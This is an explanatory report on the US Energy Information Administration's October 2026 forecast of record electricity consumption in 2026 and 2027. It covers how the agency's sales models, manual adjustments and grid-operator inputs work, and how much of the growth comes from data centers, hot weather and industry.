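# The US Energy Information Administration's forecast of record electricity use in 2026 and 2027, and the part played by data centers

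## What did the EIA forecast, and what do its figures count?

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. It collects data on the oil, gas, coal and electricity that the country produces and uses. Every month it publishes the Short-Term Energy Outlook (STEO), which forecasts US energy markets through the end of the next calendar year. US electricity demand hardly grew for nearly two decades, but it is now growing again. A main cause is the spread of data centers, which are buildings full of computer servers that store data, run internet services and, increasingly, train and operate artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

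The October 2026 issue of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) opens with a notice that, by law, no other government officer or employee has to approve the agency's data, analyses or forecasts, and that the report does not represent the views of the government department to which the EIA belongs. The EIA released that issue on 6 October but fixed its inputs on 1 October, so the forecast does not specifically account for market events after that date. The November issue came out on 10 November, and the next is due on 8 December.

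### The October forecast

In October the EIA forecast that the United States would use 4,288 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in 2026 and 4,356 billion in 2027. Both totals would exceed the record of 4,195 billion kWh set in 2025. Reuters reported the forecast on the day of its release, and Folha de S.Paulo published the article in Portuguese as *Consumo de energia nos EUA deve bater recordes em 2026 e 2027* (2026). Electricity use would rise by 93 billion kWh (2.2%) in 2026 and 68 billion (1.6%) in 2027. Enerdata, an energy research company, gives the same percentages in its summary, *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

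A kilowatt-hour is the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. The average residential customer used 10,479 kWh in 2025, according to the August issue of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), so the increase for 2026 equals the yearly use of nearly nine million homes.

People who plan grids and power plants usually use gigawatts (GW), which measure the rate of electricity use or production at a given moment. One gigawatt sustained for all 8,760 hours of a year is 8.76 billion kWh. The 93 billion kWh of growth in 2026 is therefore an average of about 10.6 GW, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors running continuously. The 68 billion kWh for 2027 is about 7.8 GW.

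These are averages over a year, but demand varies widely by season. In August the EIA expected Americans to use 1,016 billion kWh in the second quarter of 2026 and 1,217 billion in the third, when air conditioners run most. That averages about 465 GW in the second quarter and 551 GW in the third, a difference about eight times the whole year's growth. Whether a grid can cope on its hottest afternoon depends on peak demand, which an annual total doesn't show.

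The Reuters report attributes the record use first to data centers for AI and cryptocurrency, and then to homes and businesses switching from fossil fuels to electricity for heat and transport. *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (DiSavino, 2026), a January Reuters report on that month's outlook, gave the same explanation almost word for word. The EIA's own explanation differs slightly. Its September *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) attributes record use to data center development and increased manufacturing, and the passage on consumption does not mention heating or electric cars.

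### Consumption, sales, load and generation

The October headline figures measure total consumption, which is retail sales plus direct use. Retail sales are the electricity that utilities and other suppliers sell to final customers. Direct use is electricity that a factory or other site generates and consumes itself. Many pulp, paper and lumber mills do this, mostly with plants that produce heat and power together. Direct use was about 3.3% of total consumption in 2025, according to the EIA's explanatory page *Use of electricity*.

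The August issue defines direct use a little more broadly, to include electricity that a plant supplies to an adjacent or co-located facility when the EIA has no information on the revenue. Electricity that a data center gets from its own gas turbines, or from those of a plant next door, could therefore be counted as direct use rather than commercial sales. In August the EIA forecast that direct use would rise only from 137 billion kWh in 2025 to 141 billion in 2027, so its forecast does not include a surge in this kind of supply.

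The August tables give figures for every step between the power plant and the customer. Within a single issue, these figures add up, apart from rounding. The August totals for 2026 and 2027 differ from October's because the EIA changed its forecast between the two issues.

| Billion kWh, August 2026 issue | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation (plants of at least one megawatt) | 4,430 | 4,508 | 4,632 |
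| Plus net imports | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Minus losses and unaccounted for | 247 | 248 | 255 |
| **Total consumption** | **4,195** | **4,268** | **4,391** |
| Retail sales | 4,058 | 4,130 | 4,251 |
| Direct use | 137 | 138 | 141 |
| Small-scale solar (outside the total) | 93 | 105 | 114 |

Generation is higher than consumption mainly because wires and transformers turn some of the electricity into heat. Losses and unaccounted-for electricity make up about 5.5% of the supply in the 2026 column, a figure that also includes estimation error and differences in timing. According to a note in the EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), generation data follow the calendar month, while sales data come from bills that cover 28 to 35 days and often straddle two months.

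The EIA's wording makes it easy to confuse retail sales of electricity with total consumption, which also includes direct use, and the resulting error can be serious. In September the agency forecast retail sales of 4,135 billion kWh in 2026. Adding about 135 billion kWh of direct use gives the 4,270 billion that news reports quoted that month as US power demand. For 2027 the agency forecast sales of 4,211 billion kWh and total consumption of 4,349 billion, but the text of the September issue calls the sales figure "total electricity consumption". A reader who compared that figure with total consumption in 2025, which was 4,195 billion kWh, would expect demand to rise by 16 billion kWh in two years, instead of the 154 billion that the EIA forecast in September.

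Grid operators measure demand as load, the electricity a grid must supply, including losses on the wires. The EIA calculates a region's load by adding the net flow from neighboring regions to what the power industry's plants generate there. In August it expected plants in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC, to generate 931 billion kWh in 2026 against a load of 902 billion, with the surplus going to neighboring regions. California relies on imports because it generates just over 190 billion kWh against a load of nearly 264 billion. Load leaves out most of the electricity that factories generate for themselves, so a growth rate for load in Texas or PJM is not directly comparable with one for national consumption.

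The EIA also gives two figures for generation. The November issue of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts almost 4,390 billion kWh in 2026 from the electric power sector, meaning utilities and independent power producers, and 4,539 billion for the country as a whole. The rest comes from plants at industrial and commercial sites. For 2027 the national figure is 4,595 billion, an increase of 1.2%. Almost all of the 251 billion kWh gap between November's 4,539 billion and October's 4,288 billion is the usual difference between generation and consumption, not an increase in the forecast over those five weeks.

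Rooftop solar mostly falls outside these totals. The EIA counts generation only from plants of at least one megawatt (a thousandth of a gigawatt), and it lists smaller solar systems on a separate line. The consumption figure leaves out electricity that a family uses from its own panels. It does include electricity that households buy from a solar company that owns the panels on their homes, because the EIA counts those purchases as retail sales. The 2026 total therefore leaves out at most the 105 billion kWh in the table, which is about 2.5% of the total. The EIA expected small-scale solar output to rise by 12 billion kWh in 2026 and, in the same issue, expected consumption as it measures it to rise by 73 billion, so Americans' actual use of electricity is probably growing somewhat faster than the headline rate.

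### The four sectors

The EIA divides retail sales among four kinds of customer. The residential sector, with 37.3% of sales in 2025, consists of homes, where heating and cooling are the largest uses. Because both depend on the weather, residential sales vary more from year to year than sales to the other sectors. The commercial sector, with 36.8%, includes offices, shops, public buildings and most data centers. Lighting was once its largest use, but lamps have become more efficient, and computers and office equipment together now use the most electricity.

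Industrial customers bought 25.7%. Factories account for about 71% of the sector's purchases, mining for 13%, construction for 11% and agriculture for 5%. The remaining 0.2% of total sales goes to transportation, which in these statistics means mostly public transit systems. Charging an electric car at home counts toward residential sales.

The EIA has no separate sector for data centers, and they may not all be counted as commercial. It relies on utilities to sort their customers. Some utilities go by the customer's line of business, using standard industry codes. Others go by the size of the customer's demand under their rate schedules, and may well class a very large data center as industrial. Utilities also change their definitions from time to time, which can move sales from one sector to the other without any change in what customers use. Growth in commercial sales is the best regular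 sign of data center growth in the EIA's monthly figures, but an indirect one.

The October forecast for 2026 has residential sales of 1,541 billion kWh, commercial sales of 1,549 billion and industrial sales of 1,055 billion. With about 7 billion for transportation, sales total 4,152 billion, which leaves 136 billion for direct use, consistent with the earlier issues. If the forecast holds, commercial customers will buy more electricity than households in 2026 as a whole. Households bought more in every year from 2016 to 2025, although the gap had shrunk to about 22 billion kWh by 2025.

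### What counts as a record

The EIA counts a year's electricity use as a record if it is the highest annual total since its figures begin. The total is not adjusted for population, the size of the economy or the weather. It can also set a record when one of its parts does not. Industrial sales of 1,055 billion kWh in 2026 would still be below the 1,064 billion kWh that industry bought in 2000, as Folha de S.Paulo notes. Industry would pass that peak in 2027 if sales grew by the 2.7% that the EIA forecasts.

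From 1950 to 2007, US electricity consumption set a new record almost every year. It fell in only 12 years between 1950 and 2025, and nine of those declines came after 2007. Consumption in 2025 was 14 times what it had been in 1950.

Growth in electricity demand slowed in the mid-2000s and averaged only 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2019. BIC Magazine's *After more than a decade of little change* explains that the population and the economy kept growing, but more efficient equipment and a shift from manufacturing to services, which tend to need less energy, offset the effect on electricity use. From 2020 to 2025, demand grew by an average of about 1.7% a year. Starting from 2020 makes growth look faster because demand was low that year, the first of the pandemic. Retail electricity sales grew by about 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2025, but by only about 1.1% a year from 2019 to 2025.

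Records are set more often when demand grows faster. When demand rises by 0.1% a year, one mild summer or a weak year for industry can keep the total below an earlier peak. At 1.7%, it takes a larger shock. That happened in 2023, when retail sales fell by 1.3% because households bought 59 billion kWh less than the year before. Commercial sales still rose that year. Total sales then reached new highs in 2024 and 2025, and the October forecast would extend the run to four years. A new record therefore shows little more than that demand is growing and has not been interrupted lately.

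The EIA made a stronger claim in January 2026, when it forecast the fastest four-year growth in US electricity demand since 2000 and named data centers as the cause. Trade publications put the claim in their headlines, as in OK Energy Today's *EIA—Data Centers fuel strongest 4-year growth in US electricity demand* (2026). The four years are 2024 through 2027, so the growth is measured from 2023, when retail sales were 3,874 billion kWh. Subtracting about 140 billion kWh of direct use from October's total for 2027 leaves sales of roughly 4,216 billion kWh, nearly 9% more than in 2023.

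The next-largest four-year increase in the EIA's sales table, which begins in 2016, is 6.9%, from 2020 to 2024, and it started from the pandemic low. Since demand was flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s, only the first years of the century could have had comparable growth. The January claim therefore still holds after the October revisions, though it depends partly on starting from 2023, when sales dipped. From 2022 to 2027, sales would grow by about 1.4% a year, compared with 2.1% a year from 2023 to 2027.

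Between January and October, the EIA shifted some of its forecast growth in electricity use from 2027 to 2026. In January it expected total consumption to rise by 58 billion kWh in 2026 and by 108 billion in 2027. In October it forecast almost the same two-year increase, 161 billion kWh instead of 166 billion, but expected more than half of it in 2026.

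## How does the EIA make the forecast?

The EIA forecasts retail sales with a set of statistical equations, one for each kind of customer in each part of the country, and adds direct use separately. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook Retail Electricity Sales Module* (2023) describes these equations, none of which has an input for data centers. The growth that the EIA expects from data centers therefore has to come mainly from its analysts' manual adjustments and from forecasts by the grid operators in Texas and the mid-Atlantic.

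### The data

The EIA learns how much electricity Americans buy by surveying the companies that sell it. Each month about 500 of them, including most investor-owned utilities, report their sales and revenue for each sector on Form EIA-861M. The annual Form EIA-861 includes the same breakdown. About 1,100 smaller utilities report only their total sales on a short version of the annual form, except once every five years, when they complete the full form. The EIA uses the monthly responses to estimate what the annual filers sold each month. If a small utility connects a large data center, the monthly figures may miss much of the new demand until the utility files its annual form.

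Survey results take time to arrive, so the EIA estimates sales in the latest months using weekly figures on electricity output from the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities. The institute's nine regions do not match the EIA's, but its output figures correlate strongly with total retail sales. Because the figures measure total output, they can show that a region is using more electricity but not which customers are using it.

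The equations also use forecasts of the weather and the economy. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration supplies the weather data as degree days, which measure how far a day's average temperature is from 65°F. A day that averages 80°F counts as 15 cooling degree days, and one that averages 50°F counts as 15 heating degree days. The EIA weights each state's degree days by the state's current population, so a hot state counts for more as people move there.

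The economic forecasts come from a model of the US economy owned by S&P Global, a financial data company. The EIA runs that model with its own energy price forecasts, which keeps the figures for income and jobs consistent with the rest of the outlook. These inputs change from month to month. In September the EIA expected the US economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027, and in October it expected 2.6%.

### The equations

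The EIA makes separate forecasts for the nine census divisions, which are groups of neighboring states, and splits Alaska and Hawaii from the rest of the Pacific division. In each area it uses linear regression to measure how sales have moved in the past with weather, prices and other inputs, then applies those relationships to forecasts of the inputs. It adds up the sectors to get a total for each area, then adds up the areas to get the national total.

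For commercial customers, a regression on the inputs that the EIA lists has this general form:

Sₜ = b₀ + b₁Pₜ + b₂Cₜ + b₃Yₜ + b₄CDDₜ + b₅HDDₜ + b₆Eₜ + b₇Sₜ₋₁ + Mₜ + eₜ

Here S is the area's commercial sales in month t, in billion kWh per day. P is the commercial electricity price, C is the consumer price index, Y is personal disposable income, CDD and HDD are the cooling and heating degree days, and E is private-sector employment. Most of the EIA's equations also include a lagged term, such as the previous month's sales (Sₜ₋₁), because unusually high or low sales tend to persist. M covers seasonal adjustments and corrections for unusual months, such as one with a hurricane, and e is the part of sales that the other terms don't account for. The regression estimates the coefficients b₀ to b₇. The EIA's document doesn't give their values or the exact equations, which may differ between areas.

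The document reports that degree days have a statistically significant effect on commercial sales in every area, and that employment does in most. The electricity price usually has no significant effect. The EIA uses employment because it has no monthly measure of what shops, offices and other services produce. The EIA's older *Regional Short-Term Energy Model (RSTEM) Overview* calls hours worked or wages a proxy for commercial output. A shop or an office needs more light and air conditioning when it has more staff and longer hours, so the proxy makes sense for them.

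The equations for the other sectors use different inputs:

| Sector | What the equation predicts | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Residential | Average use per customer | Electricity price, consumer prices, income, degree days |
| Commercial | Total sales | Electricity price, consumer prices, income, degree days, private employment |
| Industrial | Total sales | Electricity price, consumer prices, natural gas price, industrial production |
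| Transportation | Total sales | Private employment, time of year |

To forecast home electricity use, the EIA multiplies average use per customer by the number of customers, which it expects to grow as fast as the number of households. Weather matters most in the equation for average use, which includes the previous month's degree days as well as the current month's because many bills cover parts of two months. The EIA does not use customer numbers for the commercial sector because they can jump when utilities reclassify customers between commercial and industrial.

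The main input to the industrial equation is an index of industrial production that gives more weight to industries that buy more electricity. The equation leaves out the weather because factories use most of their electricity to run their processes. It also includes the price of natural gas because some factories can burn gas to generate their own power when grid electricity is expensive. In some areas, most visibly New England, the EIA also corrects for years in which utilities moved large customers from one sector to another.

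### What the equations miss

The EIA's 2023 document does not mention data centers. It describes cooling, heating, ventilation and lighting as the main commercial uses of electricity and puts office computers among the rest. The EIA's website still carried this version in September 2025, and no newer one appears to be public. The index page of the EIA's *Handbook of Energy Modeling Methods* (2024), which collects such documents, says that the agency is still developing the handbook and that some sections are not yet available. The EIA may therefore have changed its equations since 2023 without publishing a description.

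An example shows how much the missing input could matter. A 1 GW data center running at 80% of capacity uses about 7.0 billion kWh a year (0.8 × 8.76 billion kWh). US commercial customers bought roughly 1,490 billion kWh in 2025, so this one site would add nearly 0.5% to their purchases. It would also account for more than a tenth of the growth in commercial sales that the EIA forecast in October for 2026.

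Suppose the data center has 300 permanent staff, out of roughly 135 million private-sector jobs in the United States. If commercial sales rose in proportion to employment, those jobs would raise the forecast by about 3 million kWh, less than 0.05% of what the site uses. Construction crews are much larger, but most workers leave around the time the servers start drawing power. The equation would also miss the site if a utility classed it as industrial, because a data center adds little or nothing to factory output.

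Past sales help only a little. Suppose the data center opens in the last month for which the EIA has data, adding 19 million kWh a day to sales, and the coefficient on the previous month's sales is 0.5. The equation would carry half of the extra demand into the first month of the forecast, a quarter into the second and less than 2% into the sixth, although the data center would still be running at the same rate. The real coefficients may be higher or lower, but any value below one would make the extra demand fade from the forecast.

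If the EIA re-estimated the equations once more of the past sales figures included data centers, the regression would attribute some of their growth to other inputs that were rising at the same time, such as income or employment. The resulting forecasts would be accurate only if data centers kept growing in step with those inputs. Data centers have lately grown much faster, so the EIA needs another way to include them.

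### Add factors

An add factor is a manual adjustment that an EIA analyst makes to a model's output. Most of the regressions have one. The EIA uses add factors for "issues that might not be adequately portrayed in the model" and gives long power outages and extreme weather as examples. A new data center fits that description too. In the example above, an analyst could add 19 million kWh a day to the area's commercial sales from the month the site is due to open. The analyst would have to judge whether the data center will open on time, how quickly it will fill with servers and how heavily they will be used.

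The EIA published some assumptions of this kind for Texas in its September 2024 outlook. It made a separate estimate for "large flexible loads" on the grid that supplies most of the state, which is run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). These loads are very large customers, such as data centers and cryptocurrency miners, that can reduce their use when power is scarce. The EIA expected them to use 54 billion kWh in 2025. In a slower case, it assumed that no more of them would connect after the end of 2024, when it expected their capacity to be 6.5 GW. They would then use about 37 billion kWh, which is 65% of what they would use at full capacity all year. At the same rate, the 1 GW data center would use 5.7 billion kWh a year instead of 7.0 billion.

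These assumptions had a large effect on the forecast for the whole grid. The EIA expected ERCOT's load to grow by 5% in 2025. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, growth would have been 1% in the slower case and 10% in a case where large flexible loads used 50% more electricity than expected. The EIA kept fuel costs and all other customers' demand the same in each case.

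### Forecasts from grid operators

The EIA also draws on forecasts from the grid operators ERCOT and PJM, which serve the two regions where it expects data center demand to grow fastest. The EIA's *We expect rapid electricity demand growth in Texas and the mid-Atlantic* (2025) explains that the agency puts the operators' monthly demand projections directly into its sales forecasts for the relevant regions. According to the EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026), the February 2026 outlook combined the latest forecasts from both operators with forecasts of the economy and the weather.

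Neither article explains how the EIA converts a grid operator's load forecast into retail sales. The EIA has to subtract losses and, because a load forecast combines all types of customer, split the growth between commercial and industrial customers. It also has to account for the differences between grid operators' territories and regional divisions. ERCOT lies within the West South Central division (Texas, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Arkansas), and PJM covers parts of three divisions.

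The July 2025 figures show how much influence one grid operator's region can have. The EIA expected demand in ERCOT to grow by 7% in 2025 and 14% in 2026, and retail sales in the West South Central division to grow by 5% and 9%, compared with 2.2% a year for national sales. In June, it had raised its forecast growth in national commercial sales from 2% a year to 3% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Cuthrell (2025), in *Data Center Surge Drives Short-Term Energy Demand*, attributes most of that change to data centers in the ERCOT and PJM regions. Employment and the weather are unlikely to have justified so large a change, because the commercial sector includes every shop, school and office in the country.

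The EIA revises its projections when new evidence contradicts them. In December 2025 it cut its forecast of ERCOT's growth in 2026 from 15.7% to 9.6%. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that the agency based the new outlook on how much demand from large customers had come online in 2025. This was a judgment about how fast projects were being finished, which the inputs to the sales equations don't measure.

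A similar change followed in September 2026, after Texas paused new data center connections to carry out an audit. The EIA lowered its 2027 forecast for sales in the West South Central division from 829 billion kWh to 790 billion. The cut of 39 billion kWh equals the yearly use of between five and six data centers like the one in the example. The EIA also lowered the division's 2026 forecast, but only by 0.5%. For the equations to produce such a large cut for 2027, prices, incomes, jobs and expected weather would have had to change drastically within a month. The pause is a much more likely reason, and analysts again had to judge its effect on 2027 demand.

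The forecast therefore depends on the grid operators' assumptions about which projects will be built, and on the EIA's view of those assumptions. The operators also make their own judgments. PJM's *2025 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2025), for example, describes a load model and separate adjustments outside it. If PJM expects too many data centers, the EIA's forecast will also be too high unless the agency's analysts correct for the error.

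This also makes the forecast hard for outsiders to check. The EIA publishes code for its short-term forecasting system online, but checking the forecast also requires that month's add factors and the EIA's conversion of the grid operators' figures, and the text of the September outlook gives neither. A reader can see that the forecast for West South Central fell by 39 billion kWh, but not how many data centers the EIA had expected to open there or how long it assumed the pause would last.

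### From sales to power plants

The EIA uses its sales forecast to work out how much electricity power plants must produce. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook Model Documentation* (2014) explains that the demand model provides the supply model with the total generation required, and the 2023 document describes the same link. The supply model also covers direct use, so the retail sales equations exclude a data center that runs on its own gas turbines.

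Power plants would have to generate about 7.4 billion kWh to supply the 1 GW data center with 7.0 billion kWh from the grid, assuming the August outlook's average rate for losses and unaccounted-for electricity. The true figure is probably lower, because very large customers usually connect to high-voltage lines, which lose less electricity.

The EIA forecasts generation for 12 supply regions, most of which follow the boundaries of grid operators. It introduced these regions in August 2019 but kept using census divisions for retail sales, so it has to reconcile forecasts for two sets of regions. For example, ERCOT is its own supply region, but its customers' purchases are part of the sales forecast for a four-state census division.

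To forecast which plants will run, the EIA starts with its monthly inventory of existing plants and adds the ones that companies have told it they plan to open. It thinks few others are likely to start operating before the forecast ends, because plants take so long to plan, build and connect. Demand can change much more than generating capacity over that period, so extra demand mostly means running existing plants more. The EIA has published a separate scenario for faster demand growth.

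Higher demand can also raise electricity prices, but in the sales equations, higher prices would do little to reduce demand. Price has no significant effect in most of the commercial equations, and its effect on household use is often small. If a shortage of power plants or grid connections delayed new data centers, the EIA's analysts would probably have to lower the sales forecast themselves.

The EIA derives its generation forecast from its sales forecast, so the generation forecast is not independent evidence of how fast demand will grow. In its November outlook, for example, the EIA forecast slower growth in generation for 2027 because of changes in sales. It expected businesses and factories to use more electricity, but it expected households to use less because it assumed a milder summer. An error in the sales forecast, whether from the weather or from data centers that open late, would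 carry over into the generation forecast.

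## Which customers account for the growth, and how much is weather?

In its October forecast, the EIA attributes about 60% of the increase in electricity use in 2026 to commercial customers, the group that includes most data centers. Most of the rest comes from households, which ran their air conditioners more during a record-hot summer. For 2027, the EIA expects households to use slightly less electricity and industry to contribute about twice as much growth as in 2026.

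### The increase by sector

Folha de S.Paulo gives October's sales forecasts for 2026, and Enerdata gives 2027 growth rates of 2.8% for commercial customers and 2.7% for industry. The 2027 figure for households is an estimate, calculated by subtracting from the total the other sectors and about 3 billion kWh of growth in direct use, the amount the EIA expected in August and September. Because the growth rates are rounded, the estimate could be off by about 2 billion kWh either way, and some columns don't add up exactly.

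| Billion kWh, October 2026 issue | 2025 | Increase in 2026 | Share | Increase in 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 1,515 | 26 | 28% | about −7 | −10% |
| Commercial | 1,493 | 56 | 60% | 43 | 64% |
| Industrial | 1,042 | 13 | 14% | 28 | 42% |
| Direct use and transportation | 144 | −1 | −1% | 3 | 4% |
| **Total consumption** | **4,195** | **93** | **100%** | **68** | **100%** |

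The September issue's forecast was similar, with commercial sales rising from 1,493 billion kWh to 1,542 billion in 2026. That rise is 65% of the total forecast increase of 75 billion. The EIA put the share at 63% because it divides by the increase in retail sales, which was slightly larger at 77 billion. The same method gives a commercial share of 59% in October's forecast. For 2027, the EIA's September forecast attributed 56% of the increase to commercial customers and 36% to industry, which left 8% for households.

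The commercial share of the EIA's forecast growth for 2026 fell between July and October because the agency raised its household forecast by 33 billion kWh. Its commercial forecast barely changed. In July, DiSavino reported, the EIA expected commercial sales of 1,550 billion kWh in 2026, almost exactly what it expected in October. Commercial growth made up 77% of the total increase forecast in July because the EIA then expected household sales to fall.

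Growth in actual sales was even more one-sided in the first half of 2026, when commercial customers accounted for all of the net increase. According to the EIA's monthly data, Americans bought 23.7 billion kWh more electricity than in the first half of 2025. Commercial purchases rose by the same amount, while industry bought 4.3 billion kWh more and households 4.2 billion kWh less.

### Commercial sales pass household sales

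Households bought 177 billion kWh more than commercial customers in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and shops. By 2025 most of that gap had gone, and the EIA now expects commercial sales to be higher in 2026 for the first time on record. Its forecasts for the year have changed considerably:

| 2026 sales, billion kWh | Residential | Commercial | Commercial lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| February issue | 1,541 | 1,520 | −21 |
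| May issue | 1,524 | 1,527 | 3 |
| June issue | 1,512 | 1,547 | 35 |
| July issue | 1,508 | 1,550 | 42 |
| September issue | 1,527 | 1,542 | 15 |
| October issue | 1,541 | 1,549 | 8 |

In February, the EIA still expected households to buy much more electricity than commercial customers (Reuters, 2026). In the text of its May issue, it predicted that commercial customers would overtake households in 2027, although its May sales figures already had commercial customers slightly ahead in 2026 (Reuters, 2026). Facilities Dive, a trade publication for building managers, described the two sectors as roughly equal in 2026. In June, the EIA moved the date to 2026 (Reuters, 2026), returning to the date that the American Public Power Association had reported from an outlook published in 2025.

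The May issue said that commercial demand would "outpace" residential demand, referring to the amount of electricity sold rather than the growth rate. Commercial sales were already growing faster in 2025, at 2.9% compared with 2.2% for households.

Over the 12 months ending in June 2026, commercial customers bought more electricity than households, 1,517 billion kWh compared with 1,511 billion. Their lead for calendar year 2026 is less certain. The October forecast puts it at 8 billion kWh, only 3.5% of what households bought in November and December 2025, so a cold end to the year could keep households ahead. Commercial customers would then probably overtake households in 2027, when the forecast's growth rates imply a commercial lead of nearly 60 billion kWh.

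### The hot summer

The forecast for household electricity use fell by 33 billion kWh between February and July, then rose by the same amount by October. Weather probably explains most of both changes. The first quarter of 2026 had 5% fewer heating degree days than the 10-year average, despite the severe Winter Storm Fern, and households bought 1.7% less electricity than in the first quarter of 2025.

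The contiguous United States had its warmest June to August in at least 132 years, according to National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration figures in Headwaters Wire's *US natural gas generation sets summer record as renewables gain share* (2026). September was also the warmest on record, at 5°F above its 20th-century average.

In August 2026, 45 states had more cooling degree days than a year earlier, and Maryland and Rhode Island had 72% more. In this hotter weather, households bought 7.9% more electricity than in August 2025 and commercial customers 5.1% more, while industry bought 1.5% less, according to the EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Total sales rose by about 18 billion kWh, nearly a fifth of the increase forecast for the whole year.

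September was hotter than the EIA expected. In its September issue, the agency had assumed about the average number of cooling degree days for the month, which would slightly offset the heat of July and August. In October, with the actual weather known, it raised its 2026 forecast by 14 billion kWh for households and 7 billion for commercial customers, and lowered it by 4 billion for industry. The EIA now expects households to buy about 26 billion kWh more in 2026 than in 2025, but by the end of August they had bought only about 10 billion more than in the same months of 2025. The other 16 billion would have to come from the last four months, and mostly from September, because the EIA assumes a winter about as cold as the last one.

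In November, the EIA named the hot summer as a cause of growth in 2026 but did not say how much it contributed. If households had bought what the EIA expected in July, and everyone else what it expected in October, total consumption would have risen by about 60 billion kWh (1.4%) instead of 93 billion (2.2%). The 33 billion kWh difference is a reasonable rough estimate of how much the heat added to household use, although it also includes anything else the EIA changed in its household forecast after July.

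That calculation still includes the effect of the mild winter. We can estimate growth with normal weather all year from the usual growth in household sales. They rose by 0.8% a year from 2016 to 2025, and in May the EIA expected growth of about 0.5% in both 2026 and 2027. At those rates, households would add 8 to 12 billion kWh in 2026 instead of 26 billion, and total consumption would rise by 75 to 79 billion kWh, or a little under 2%. This estimate treats 2025 as a year of ordinary weather and assumes that weather has no net effect on commercial sales.

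The second assumption looks fair. Hot weather explains little of the commercial growth. From March to May, when buildings need little heating or cooling, commercial sales were 4.4% higher than a year earlier. In August they were 5.1% higher, only slightly more. Growth in January and February was much slower, probably because a mild winter reduced heating. The EIA expects growth of 3.7% for the whole year.

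Weather also explains why growth appears to slow in 2027, because the EIA's November outlook assumes a milder summer. The September and October issues both imply household sales of roughly 1,534 billion kWh in 2027, but the October issue has a higher figure for 2026. As a result, household sales rise slightly in 2027 in the September forecast and fall in the October one.

Growth slows in 2027 only because of household sales. In the October forecast, commercial and industrial sales together rise by nearly 70 billion kWh in 2026 and by slightly more than 70 billion in 2027. If the weather of 2026 repeated and household sales grew at their usual rate, total consumption would rise by roughly 85 billion kWh in 2027, instead of 68 billion. The forecast assumes a milder summer in 2027, which is still more than six months away, so weather alone could move that year's total by more than the EIA's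 monthly revisions often do.

### Manufacturing, oil and gas, and electrification

The EIA and the news reports agree on data centers but differ on what else is raising demand:

| Cause | Who names it |
|---|---|
| Data centers | The EIA and news reports |
| Cryptocurrency mining | The EIA in November 2025, and Reuters throughout 2026 |
| Manufacturing | The EIA |
| Hot weather in 2026 | The EIA |
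| Electric heating and vehicles | Mainly Reuters |

Manufacturing contributes more to the forecast growth in 2027 than in 2026. Industrial sales grew by 0.7% in 2025, and the EIA expects them to grow by 1.2% in 2026 and 2.7% in 2027. There is little sign of that acceleration so far. Industrial sales in the first half of 2026 were 0.9% higher than a year earlier, and in August they were lower. The EIA has also lowered its growth forecast for 2027. In May it expected industrial sales to grow by 4.0% that year to 1,095 billion kWh, Facilities Dive reported, while the 2.7% in the October forecast implies about 1,083 billion. The May outlook linked the growth to Texas, where the EIA expected both factories and data centers to expand.

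Oil and gas producers use electricity for pumps and compressors, and their output is rising. In September the EIA forecast that US natural gas production would grow by about 4% in 2026, mostly in the Permian and Haynesville regions, which are largely in Texas, New Mexico and Louisiana. But the EIA did not mention the industry when it explained electricity demand in September and November, and the industry's effect on the national total is probably small. Mining companies, including oil and gas producers, buy only about 135 billion kWh a year. If those purchases grew as fast as gas production, they would rise by about 5 billion kWh.

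Reuters may have taken its point about electric heating and vehicles from the EIA, because the American Public Power Association's summary of the 2025 outlook also lists "increased electrification" as a cause. Electrification is happening, but it adds little to this forecast. In May the EIA expected electricity sales to households, where most of its effect would appear, to grow by only about 8 billion kWh a year, including sales to new homes.

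The gross effect of electrification could be larger than that. More efficient appliances and rooftop solar panels reduce household purchases, so a family that buys an electric car and installs panels might buy no more electricity than before. Public chargers and vehicle depots could also add to commercial sales. Sales data by sector don't separate these effects, and the data give little support for treating electrification as a cause on the same scale as data centers.

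### Are data centers driving the growth?

The claim that data centers are driving the growth has become stronger since the start of 2026. In January, according to BIC Magazine's *EIA forecasts strongest four-year growth in US electricity*, the driving factor was demand from "large computing centers". Reuters wrote in February that demand was rising "in part" because of data centers, and from May it wrote "in large part". The commercial share of the 2026 increase also rose in the EIA's forecasts, from 47% in February to 77% in July, but it has since fallen to 60%.

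That 60% also includes any growth at shops, schools and offices, though those customers may be adding very little. Commercial sales fell by a total of 0.5% from 2016 to 2019, even though the economy grew and some data centers were being built. If all other commercial customers used no more electricity in 2026 than in 2025, data centers would account for the sector's entire increase of 56 billion kWh. If those other customers used 1% more, they would add at most 15 billion kWh, leaving about 40 billion for data centers, or 44% of the national increase.

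Counting the data centers that utilities class as industrial would raise data centers' share of the growth, but not by much in 2026 unless other industrial customers cut back, because industrial sales are forecast to grow by only 13 billion kWh. Data centers are therefore very likely the largest single cause of growth in 2026, at roughly half the total. The hot summer is the second largest. Describing the year's growth as "driven by data centers" is fair if it means they are the largest cause, but a reader could easily take it to mean they account for nearly all of it.

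For 2027, the same calculation attributes between 28 and 43 billion kWh of the 68 billion kWh increase to data centers, or 41% to 64%. This estimate is less certain than the one for 2026, because industry is forecast to add another 28 billion kWh and the sales figures don't show how much of that is factories. If it is mostly factories, manufacturing would rival data centers as a cause of growth, and the EIA's September wording, which names both, would describe 2027 better than the headlines do. The 2027 forecast also depends much more than the 2026 forecast on projects that have not yet opened, particularly in Texas.

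Electricity sales by sector don't show how much of the growth comes from AI. In its November 2025 outlook, the EIA attributed growth in the region that includes Texas to cryptocurrency mining as well as data centers, and Facilities Dive lists bitcoin miners and cloud computing among the commercial customers behind the increase. A headline that credits AI with the record therefore makes a narrower claim than the EIA does.

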